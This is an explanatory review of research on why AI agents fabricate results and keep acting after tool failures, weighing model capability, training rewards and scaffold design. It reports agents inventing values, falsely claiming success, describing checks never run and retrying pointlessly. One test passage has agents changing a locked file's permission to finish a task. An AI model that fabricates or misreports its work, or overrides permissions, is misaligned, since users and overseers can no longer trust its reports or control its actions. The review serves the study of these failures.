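# Why AI agents fabricate results and keep acting after errors: model capability, training or scaffold

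## How an agent runs, and three explanations for its failures

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a database query or a web search, reads the result and chooses its next step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do research. Agents sometimes report results they never obtained, or keep acting despite evidence that they should stop. Researchers have looked for the cause in what the model can do, what its training rewarded, and the software that runs it.

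*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent for the total revenue in a sales table. The agent's query returns only half of the rows but marks the result as a success. The agent adds up those rows and reports $32,000, but the correct total is $48,750. The case comes from a study that used fault injection, which means making a tool fail on purpose to see how the agent responds.

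### One run, step by step

A language model takes in text, outputs text and stops. It has no memory between calls, and it can request a tool call but cannot carry one out, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The scaffold is the software around the model that handles the rest. It consists of the prompts, the tool interface, the parser that reads the model's output, the memory, and the control loop that feeds results back and determines when a run ends. Many authors call all of this the "harness". Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and parsing and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms.

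A run begins with a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex assembles its prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, notes on permissions and the current folder, and then the user's request. For the sales task, the prompt would contain the question and a description of a database tool.

The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, and the model writes either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. The parser determines which it is. Current model interfaces deliver a tool call as a separate, structured object, which makes misreading less likely. Simpler scaffolds search the text for a marker such as "Final Answer:", so reading the output correctly depends heavily on the parser's rules. In the example, the model requests the rows of the sales table, the parser recognises the request, and the scaffold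 runs the query.

The query's result is called the observation. The scaffold adds it to the prompt as text and calls the model again. The model has still had no direct access to the database; it has only some of the rows and a mark of success. This is an unsignalled failure because the incomplete result is marked as a success, whereas a reply of "permission denied" would have been a signalled one. If the text includes the table's full row count, it shows that rows are missing. If it does not, the agent has to run a second query to count the rows, and an agent that skips this check will add up only the rows it has.

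A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A warning from an early step reaches later steps only if the shortened version includes it.

Codex repeats its loop until the model stops asking for tools and writes a message to the user, which ends the turn. In Bolin's example, the message tells the user that the agent has added the file they asked for. The loop would end there whether or not the file existed. The basic design goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which introduced a way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning, actions and observations. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a ReAct run repeats until the model issues a "finish" action with an answer or the run reaches a limit on the number of steps. Kaynar and colleagues gave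 their agents 20 steps. Neither way of ending depends on the work being right. An agent that answers 32,000 ends its run just as it would with the correct answer, 48,750, and an agent that keeps issuing useless calls can continue until its steps run out.

### What to call the failures

An agent fabricates when it states as fact a value, result or action that nothing it received supports. An invented figure is still a fabrication even if it happens to be correct. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, similarly argues that a confabulated memory can be true by luck, but is still confabulated because it lacks the right causal link to the past.

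The sales answer is hard to classify by this test. The sum is correct for the rows the agent received, but the claim that it covers the whole table is unsupported. The query ran without an error, but that is weak evidence for the claim, since such a query can still drop rows. "Fabrication" therefore seems a fair label, though barely. Kaynar and colleagues, who grade answers against the true figure, do count the answer as a fabrication. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, calls an answer "fabricated" if it asserts values although no tool call ran, or claims a change to the data that never succeeded. Under that definition, the sales answer would be merely wrong. Either definition is defensible, but the two studies' fabrication rates measure different things.

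In an ordinary mistake, the agent has the information it needs but still makes an error, such as retrieving every row and adding them up incorrectly, or picking a clumsy tool for the job. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), an audit of agents in industrial workflows, separates such mistakes from hallucination in its instructions to an automated judge. Under these instructions, calling a tool that does not exist or claiming success too early counts as hallucination, but choosing a poor but available tool or correctly reporting a limitation does not. Identifying 32 degrees but writing 52 also counts as hallucination, though others would call it a slip.

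A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends the listener to believe it. A final message can rarely establish that. Nothing in the sales case suggests that the agent's reasoning included the figure 48,750 or any doubt about 32,000. If the agent had mentioned the missing rows in its notes and then hidden them in its answer, that would be a reason to suspect deception.

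Many researchers prefer the word "confabulation" for fabrication that fills a gap when no intent to deceive has been established. The word comes from neurology. According to *Confabulations (I)* (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011), Sergei Korsakoff described patients whose "pseudo-reminiscences" were false but sincerely meant, and later physicians, including Wernicke and Kraepelin, gave the phenomenon its present name. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a patient with frontal brain damage who had been married for thirty years but said it was four months. When asked how he then came to have four children, he answered that they were adopted.

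De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, think "confabulation" fits language models better than "hallucination" does, because a model that produces text perceives nothing. They say the likeness to human confabulation is in behaviour, and that the mechanisms are fundamentally different. They also exclude a model that repeats an error from its training data, because it is just misinformed. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use a narrower definition, in which a confabulation is both wrong and arbitrary, so that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that, asked what a certain cancer drug targets, is sometimes right and sometimes wrong under identical instructions. If every rerun of the sales task produced 32,000, that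 answer would not be a confabulation in their sense. An agent that wrote down a plausible total after its query returned nothing would be the clearer case.

An agent reports false success when it claims a task is done but the state of the environment shows that it is not. Anthropic distinguishes between the transcript, which is the full record of what an agent wrote and did, and the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, the transcript may include the agent's statement that it has booked a flight, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

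Unjustified persistence is continuing to act when evidence available to the agent shows that the action has failed, cannot succeed or is not permitted. It does not include continuing after a failure that left no trace, because the agent had no evidence of it. Some retries are also justified. A locked database may open a second later, but a refusal of permission will usually stand however often the agent asks. The alternative to unjustified persistence is abstention, which means declining to answer or act, or reporting that the task could not be done. Abstention is the right result when an agent knows it has only half a table and no way to get the rest.

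A single run can contain several of these. Suppose the user had also asked the agent to save the total in a shared folder. The agent adds up half the table, tries to save the file, is denied permission, and repeats the same command nine times. Then it writes that it saved the file and checked the total against last month's report, which it never opened. The partial sum, the repeated commands, the false claim about the file and the invented check are separate failures that may have separate causes, so a grader who gives the run a single label loses most of this information.

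### Three explanations and what would tell them apart

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which produces a base model. In post-training, they fine-tune it on examples of good responses, train it on judgements about which of two responses is better, and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For an agent, the attempt is a whole run, and the reward may be a single score at the end. If a high-scoring run contains an unsupported sentence, training can reinforce that sentence along with the rest of the run.

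On the capability explanation, the model lacks the knowledge or ability to detect the problem. It reads the truncated rows without registering that such a table should be longer. On the training explanation, the model could have noticed the problem, or could have said it was unsure, but training rewarded definite answers more. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue for a version of this explanation, in which training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer scores zero. On the scaffold explanation, the surrounding software causes the failure or doesn't stop it. The database tool marked a partial result as a success, and the control loop accepted the first answer.

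These accounts lead to different expectations about what happens when an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| If the cause is mainly | A more capable model, similar training, same scaffold | Same starting model and scaffold, new reward | Same trained model, new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Fewer wrong totals, as the model gets better at spotting missing rows | Little change, unless the training also teaches the skill | Little change, unless the scaffold does the spotting |
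| Training | Little change, or more wrong totals if the model is better at earning the old reward | Fewer wrong totals once "the table is incomplete" earns credit | The tendency to answer regardless turns up in other scaffolds too |
| Scaffold | Wrong totals from most models in that scaffold | Little change | Wrong totals drop when the tool reports the missing rows as an error |

Real experiments rarely separate the explanations this cleanly. The comparison in the first column is the hardest to run, because swapping one company's model for another's changes the training as well as the ability. Comparing one model at several stages of its training comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward, though training can also add skills.

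The last column can also be misread. Suppose a developer adds a row count to the tool's output and the agent starts reporting the shortfall. This shows that the model can use a warning when it gets one and that the scaffold can prevent the failure. It does not explain why the agent did not count the rows itself, which could still be due to ability or training.

*AgentAM* (2026), which describes an assistant for tuning a metal 3D-printing process, reports a test that changed the scaffold but not the model. With the tool layer removed, the model wrote a fake tool call as ordinary text in 80.4% of runs. It usually stopped there, so a user would have received markup instead of an answer. In 17.5% of runs it also invented the tool's result, in one case a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval. The same model had no need to invent tool calls when its tools were attached, so the scaffold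 clearly matters. But the prompt still told the model to use tools for every quantitative answer, which, as the paper acknowledges, probably encouraged the fake calls. A neutral prompt might well have produced fewer fabrications.

### When two factors are jointly needed

The blame for a failure often can't be divided between model capability, training and scaffold, and Gurram's study is a good example. It covers 13 models, among them GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The scaffold let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same output, and its parser looked for the final answer first. When a model wrote both, the run ended before the tool had run, and the user received a "result" from a query that never happened. In 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported tool results when no call had gone through.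 Gurram attributes this largely to the parser's rule.

Suppose, to illustrate the difficulty with made-up numbers, that model A writes a tool request and its answer together in 40 of 100 runs, and model B never does. With this parser, A fabricates results in those 40 runs and B in none. Switching to a parser that stops at the request and runs the tool would prevent all 40 fabrications, provided A then reports faithfully what it receives. Keeping this parser but replacing A with B would also prevent all 40. Crediting each change with the fabrications it prevents therefore gives a total of 80, when there were only 40.

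Which factor people call the cause then depends on what they take as given. A developer who rents a model and writes the scaffold will fix the parser, while a laboratory that trains models for thousands of scaffolds it will never see has reason to work on the model's habit. An experiment that tests all four combinations can show how much each change matters with and without the other. The experimenter can then calculate the interaction between the two factors, which is how much the effect of one depends on the other.

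Training and scaffold can combine in the same way to make a model appear to fail when it has not. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), a strict parser accepted a decision only on a line beginning with "DECISION:". After an additional stage of preference training, one model began using an equivalent label. The strict parser failed to read 13.2% of that model's 576 responses, while a parser that also accepted labels such as "VERDICT:" failed to read 0.5%. The choice of parser made no difference for twelve leading models. An experimenter using only the strict parser would have concluded that the preference training had damaged the model.

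The error can also make a model look better than it is. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, reports that an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra saw what looked like a substantial gain from a newer model and was about to tell the company's researchers. The transcripts showed that the model habitually limited how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness in that test. When Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

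## What theory predicts about guessing and stopping

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will state falsehoods even if every sentence it learned from was true. They argue separately that developers then grade models in a way that favours a guess over "I don't know". The first argument is about what a model can learn, and only the second is about incentives. Both are about answering questions, so applying them to agents takes extra steps.

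### Why a base model makes errors

Plausible statements on a subject, such as people's birthdays, are either valid (the set V) or errors (the set E). A base model gives each statement a probability. Its error rate is the total probability it gives to E, which is how often it would write something false if it wrote freely.

Kalai and colleagues relate this to a task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to label a given statement as valid or not. Half of the test statements come from the same error-free source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can serve as a classifier here. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

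error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to errors. It is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training source.

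The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the classifier labels it valid only if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. True statements below the threshold also lead to errors, though less directly. In a calibrated model, the total probability below the threshold matches the share of training text there. True statements can account for little of that probability, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

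Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities by one factor would improve its predictions, and training would make that correction. A model can still avoid errors by being badly calibrated. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, gives the example of a model that always outputs "I don't know". This model never states a falsehood, even though it misclassifies nearly every true statement. The bound still holds because the model's δ is close to 1.

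### Facts that appear only once

Better models avoid some errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, reliably gets the correct count of one. Birthdays are harder because no pattern connects a name to a date, so a model that has never come across someone's birthday can't work it out.

Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how much a model has not seen. This is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose ten training statements give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two obscure chemists' birthdays once each. The singleton rate is 2/10. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this also estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new.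 The model may well have memorised the two chemists' birthdays, which are counted only to estimate how many other birthdays are missing from the training data.

So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The exact theorem subtracts three terms from this bound: δ, a small term for the number of wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The last term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier paper, has a version of the bound without prompts or "I don't know" answers. It also shows that the bound can't be much higher in general, because one can construct a calibrated model that errs at about this rate.

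Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before. As they raised the share of film facts that appeared once from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. It could stay below the singleton rate because miscalibration rose too. They then fine-tuned small, old language models on invented biographies. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of one of these models, T5-small, false statements fell by roughly 40% and miscalibration rose, a tradeoff the bound allows.

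None of this explains the $32,000 sales total. The correct figure was in a database, not in the training text, so its rarity there is irrelevant. The general bound does cover prompts, which include an agent's observations, but it can't be calculated until someone measures how well the model can tell a complete table from a truncated one. Singletons matter more when a query returns nothing and the agent answers from memory.

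### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A base model's errors don't have to persist after post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They think errors persist largely because of how developers grade models.

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, including SWE-bench, which scores software patches by whether they pass a set of tests.

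The paper proposes stating a required confidence, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 75%, this formula gives a deduction of 3 points, though the paper says 2, apparently by mistake. The 30% guess then has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t.

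| Chance of being right | Plain grading | Required confidence 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a 2026 version in which a wrong answer scores 0 and abstaining scores t. With t at 0.75, the guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, against 0.75 for abstaining. Only the scale has changed, so guessing still scores higher than abstaining under the same conditions as before.

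Grading that counts only correct answers can hide a large difference in how often models are wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models from 2025. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By correct answers alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each error lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Abstaining on every question would score 0, slightly better than even the more cautious model.

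Developers who make a model more careful can therefore see it score worse. In the lecture, Kalai described a simple fix in which a model is asked the same question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This reduced both hallucinations and accuracy on SimpleQA for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Horokh and Rizzo, the fix raised the models' net score when the prompt included the scoring rule and lowered it when the prompt did not.

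### The same arithmetic for an agent

As an illustration, not a published theorem, suppose an agent notices that its task has failed. It can report the failure or claim success. An honest failure report earns h points, an accepted claim earns 1, and a rejected claim loses c. If the grader accepts false claims with probability q, a false claim earns q − (1 − q)c points on average, so the agent scores better by claiming success when that average is more than h.

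When c and h are both zero, fabrication scores higher on average than an honest report whenever q is above zero. Even if the grader catches nine false claims in ten, a false claim scores 0.1 points on average and an honest report scores zero. With a 3-point penalty, fabrication scores higher only if the grader accepts more than three in four false claims, the same threshold as for guessing under the 75% rule. But a student can raise the chance of a correct answer only by knowing more, while an agent can raise q without doing any more of the task, for instance by describing checks it never ran.

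*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a rule under which a model should break off a chain of reasoning and abstain once the expected reward from continuing falls below the reward for abstaining. The paper is about reasoning, not agents with tools, but the rule applies easily to agents too. If abstaining earns nothing and no outcome scores below zero, the expected reward from continuing can never be lower than the reward for abstaining, so the agent never has a reason to stop.

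If completing a task earns an agent one point, the value of continuing is roughly the chance that further steps will complete it, minus any points deducted for those steps and their expected harm. An agent that lacks permission to save a file might estimate a 2% chance that another attempt will work. If the score penalizes neither steps nor harm, continuing is worth 0.02 points and stopping is worth 0, so the agent tries again. It would stop if it earned 0.2 points for honestly reporting that it was denied permission, or if the score deducted 0.05 points for the damage another attempt might do.

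An agent's choices about when to stop and whether to fabricate affect each other. If neither extra steps nor rejected claims lower the score, the highest-scoring policy is to keep trying until the last step, then falsely claim success if the task is still unfinished. If each step lowers the score and the grader is lenient, the best policy is to give up early and fabricate. A developer who penalizes steps to curb useless retries could therefore get more false reports, unless the grader also checks the reports.

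These calculations show which behaviour a score favours, but a trained model may behave differently. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the model tries, and an agent may fabricate without calculating anything. An agent that has not noticed the failure is not choosing between an honest report and a false one.

### Whether graders check

The incentive to fabricate depends on q, so it weakens when graders check claims. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, argues that graders often don't check. A claim with a made-up citation looks as well supported as one with a real citation until someone looks up the source, which takes a lot of work.

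Some graders now deduct points for hallucinated claims. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests agents on financial requests, scores answers with and without this deduction. The deduction moved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from first place to fourth and GPT-5.6 Sol from fifth to first. Eight configurations with hallucinated claims in at least 16.5% of their responses lost between 2.54 and 7.58 points. Four GPT configurations with such claims in at most 3.1% of responses lost no more than 0.27 points. All four ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, so the comparison can't show how much of their lower hallucination rate is due to the models rather than the scaffold.

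### Whether a model can tell when to abstain

Penalising wrong answers helps only if a model can abstain on the right questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that it can't in *Incentives or Ontology?*, a direct reply to Kalai and colleagues. In their view, a transformer, the design behind current language models, must always continue the text and cannot detect when it lacks the facts, so no change of incentives can remove hallucination. Their evidence is that an external checker stopped all false answers in their tests by comparing each claim with a structured store of facts and forcing abstention when the claim failed.

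That shows that a checker with the facts can catch errors, but it does not show that rewards have no effect. A model can generate "I don't know" like any other text, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that it can learn when to do so from patterns in training data. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions without such a checker. Ackermann and Emanuilov's doubt about whether a model abstains on the right questions is more serious.

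In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that hallucination is inevitable. For any list of models that a computer could enumerate, they construct a set of correct answers on which every model is wrong at least once. Their construction counts "I don't know" as wrong, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. The proof therefore rules out a model that answers everything correctly but not one that abstains, so it doesn't contradict the example of the fixed list and calculator. It also doesn't show how often a model will fail on the questions people ask.

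*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes a stronger case for a capability limit. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. In the paper's simulation with realistic confidence scores, having the model abstain when its confidence was low cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, but also discarded 52% of the correct answers. With confidence scores as good as the best in the studies the paper reviewed, the loss was still about 28%. A new reward can make a model abstain more often, but how many correct answers are lost depends on how well the model can distinguish them from wrong ones.

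They suggest that models express doubt instead of choosing between answering and staying silent. For example, the sales agent could have given its total and added that the table might contain more rows. They argue that agents should also use their awareness of uncertainty to decide when to search, verify and stop.

Even a model that knows how likely it is to be right may not act on it. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by stating the scoring rule in the prompt. At a confidence threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Moon then supplied the probability that the model's answer was correct, so that it only had to compare two numbers. The models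 still averaged only 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule, so poor self-knowledge cannot explain the result. In the 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, four larger, leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

### How much each cause contributes

As Naboulsi notes, Kalai and colleagues name both a capability limit and an incentive as causes of fabrication but do not separate their effects empirically. There may be no single way to divide errors between the two causes, because a model may give a wrong birthday only when it both lacks the fact and is rewarded for guessing.

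The incentive argument also has a gap between benchmarks and training, because a benchmark score does not itself change a model's weights. Kalai and colleagues plausibly assume that developers optimise their models for the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, but they do not measure how strongly this affects training. Experiments can test the effect of incentives more directly by changing the reward. In one, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers.

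## What agents do when a tool fails

Researchers use fault injection to test what agents notice and what they then report. The most detailed results come from two studies from autumn 2026. Kaynar and colleagues, whose November study includes the $32,000 sales total, gave agents multi-step tasks that could be completed in more than one way. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) uses tasks that require a single value no tool call can supply.

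### Nine faults and four agents

Kaynar and colleagues wrote 30 tasks that required a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task. The agents worked with real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, so a "permission denied" message came from the operating system itself. Each task had a known answer and a second way to reach it if the first tool failed.

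The researchers tested the agents with nine tool faults. Three of them (a timeout, a network error and a locked database) cleared up half the time when the agent tried again. The other six lasted the whole run: denied permission, a login requirement, a missing file or page, garbled output, a program that stopped with an error, and partial data marked as a success. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, none among the strongest models of late 2026.

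Another model graded each of the 2,100 runs with a fault by comparing the final answer with the known one. Different judge models largely agree on this kind of grading. Any wrong or unsupported value stated as fact counted as a fabrication, even if it came from an ordinary mistake.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
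| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |

When the agents missed the right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated a result about half the time, Llama-3.1-8B about a third and DeepSeek about a sixth. Haiku solved more than three times as many tasks as the small Llama model but was less likely to report failure when it failed. General ability evidently doesn't determine how an agent reports its failures.

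Every agent fabricated most often when a tool returned partial data, and the overall rate for this fault was 38.3% of runs. Rates for the other eight faults ranged from 6.1% for a locked database to 16.4% for garbled output. Even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data. The true risk is probably higher, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for instance when the query returned a single row.

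Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, since they calculate that it accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%. About 90% of the variance comes from other sources, such as the task, chance, and particular pairings of model and fault. The ranking also depends on which faults the researchers included. One fault, partial data, accounts for about three quarters of the 6.1%, and without it the model would probably matter more than the type of fault.

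### Changing only what the tool returns

Different faults affect different tools at different points in a task, so comparisons between faults are rough. Kaynar and colleagues ran a more controlled test on 27 tasks. They broke the same tool call at the same point each time and changed only the content of the reply.

| The tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
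| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated results more than twice as often when a tool returned partial data as when it denied the request. Honest failures were about equally common in both cases, so agents that were denied mostly gave correct answers where they would otherwise have fabricated, presumably because they knew the data was unavailable and looked for it elsewhere. An agent that notices a fault may still finish the task if there is another way to get the data.

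DeepSeek fabricated results in 25% of runs with partial data and never after the tool refused outright. The gap was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, which fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% after a refusal, so hidden faults can't fully explain its fabrications.

Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee recovery either. In the main experiment, agents reached the correct answer in only 6.6% of runs where permission was denied. The test environment normally stopped them from changing the permission. When the researchers lifted that block, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from zero to 4.2%. The improvement depended on both a scaffold that allowed the repair and a model able to carry it out. The researchers counted the repair as a success, but outside a test, someone may have locked a file for good reason.

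### Accepting bad data at first sight

Kaynar and colleagues think that an agent given partial data accepts the faulty reply as valid, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on it. They call this "silent ingestion". Partial or garbled data reached an agent in 609 runs. In 554 of them the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

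Among runs with lasting faults, agents that retried more fabricated less often. Agents that repeated the same visibly failing call at most once fabricated results in 20.7% of runs, compared with 11.9% for those that repeated it twice and 7.0% for those that repeated it three times or more. In the last group, 82.2% of runs ended in an honest failure. Fabrication should have risen with the number of retries if the cause were pressure, with agents inventing results as repeated failures filled their context with confusing messages and their steps ran out.

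These figures exaggerate the contrast. Partial data doesn't produce a visible failure, so runs with that fault all fall into the group with few retries and raise its fabrication rate. A fairer comparison uses only denied permissions and login demands, which no agent could mistake for data. For these, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15% however often the agent retried. This is still evidence against the pressure explanation, which predicts more fabrication with more retries, but it doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest, because the agents chose how often to retry.

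The researchers also tested whether written reasoning protects against silent ingestion by removing the reasoning their agents normally write before each action. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall. It increased for every model and every fault, including from 38% to 52% for partial data and from 16% to 28% for garbled output.

Kaynar and colleagues think that writing out its reasoning gives the agent a chance to remark that a result looks incomplete. That is plausible, but the share of correct answers barely changed, at 45.6% with reasoning and 45.5% without. Almost all of the increase in fabrication without reasoning was matched by a drop in honest failures. If reasoning helped agents notice faults, it might also have led to more correct answers, as a clear denial did in the test that varied the reply. Perhaps reasoning helped agents admit they had no answer more than it helped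 them notice faults. The experiment can't separate these effects, and it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model to reason more.

### Errors the tool reports and errors it hides

Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, asking for things like an account balance, a stock quantity or a patient's latest test result. The model could get the answer only by calling a tool, and every call returned the same unusable reply. The only right response was to report that the lookup had failed.

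In two of the eight failure types, the tool returned the status "error" with either a server error or a timeout. In the other six, it returned the status "ok" but no usable value. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and a larger Gemini model graded the responses. Sethi and colleagues call a response dishonest if it asserts a value or if it declines for a false reason, such as an invented privacy policy. The term describes what the model wrote, not its intent. They report rates for the 688 questions within the tool's described purpose, because on the rest the model could truthfully reply that the tool doesn't offer such data.

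When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.10% of responses were dishonest. None of these came after a failure that the tool signalled. The model reported every signalled failure, so it was able to write that a lookup had failed. When the tool didn't signal the failure, the dishonesty rate was 45.3% if the tool replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 23.3% if the value was corrupted, 18.6% if it was outdated or expired, 14.0% if the reply lacked the right field, 8.1% if the result was empty and 3.5% if the reply broke off early.

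The 45.3% fabrication rate includes replies that pass on a placeholder, such as "The current balance is [REDACTED]", because the study's definition treats them the same as made-up balances. Passing on a placeholder is a failure, but most users would see at once that something had gone wrong, whereas they could not recognise an invented figure.

Sethi and colleagues found no fabrication when the tool signalled its failure. This also seems to conflict with the results of Kaynar and colleagues, whose agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs with denied permission. Those agents had to keep working after the error, and the study counted any wrong answer they later reached as fabricated. Sethi and colleagues tested a simpler decision, in which the agent needed one value, had one tool and had no other source to check. Differences between the models may also explain some of the gap. The result from Sethi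 and colleagues is good evidence about that simple decision, but a poor basis for predicting what agents will do in a long run.

Newer models also have trouble with hidden faults, where a tool's reply has the right form but wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents recovered from hidden faults about 37 percentage points less often than from visible errors, even when the prompt warned them that tools might fail. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in success on ordinary tasks but only 5 in recovery. Those models come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) similarly found that disturbing a tool's output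 reduced seven models' performance more than disturbing the tool's description, the user's request or the running environment.

### Giving the model another way to answer

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software package that comes with its own prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. They then tested three of the prompts. The dishonest rate was 24.67% with CrewAI's prompt, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 12.06% with smolagents'. It was 10.17% with a neutral prompt that had no instructions about tool output.

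CrewAI's prompt has the strongest wording requiring a final answer, which is consistent with its high fabrication rate. But the size of the gap is uncertain because the CrewAI and LlamaIndex tests replayed a single turn over a different set of items, while the others used a live loop. Tests on three more models give a cleaner comparison. Adding the instruction to rely on the tool's value raised fabrication by between 6 and 17 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

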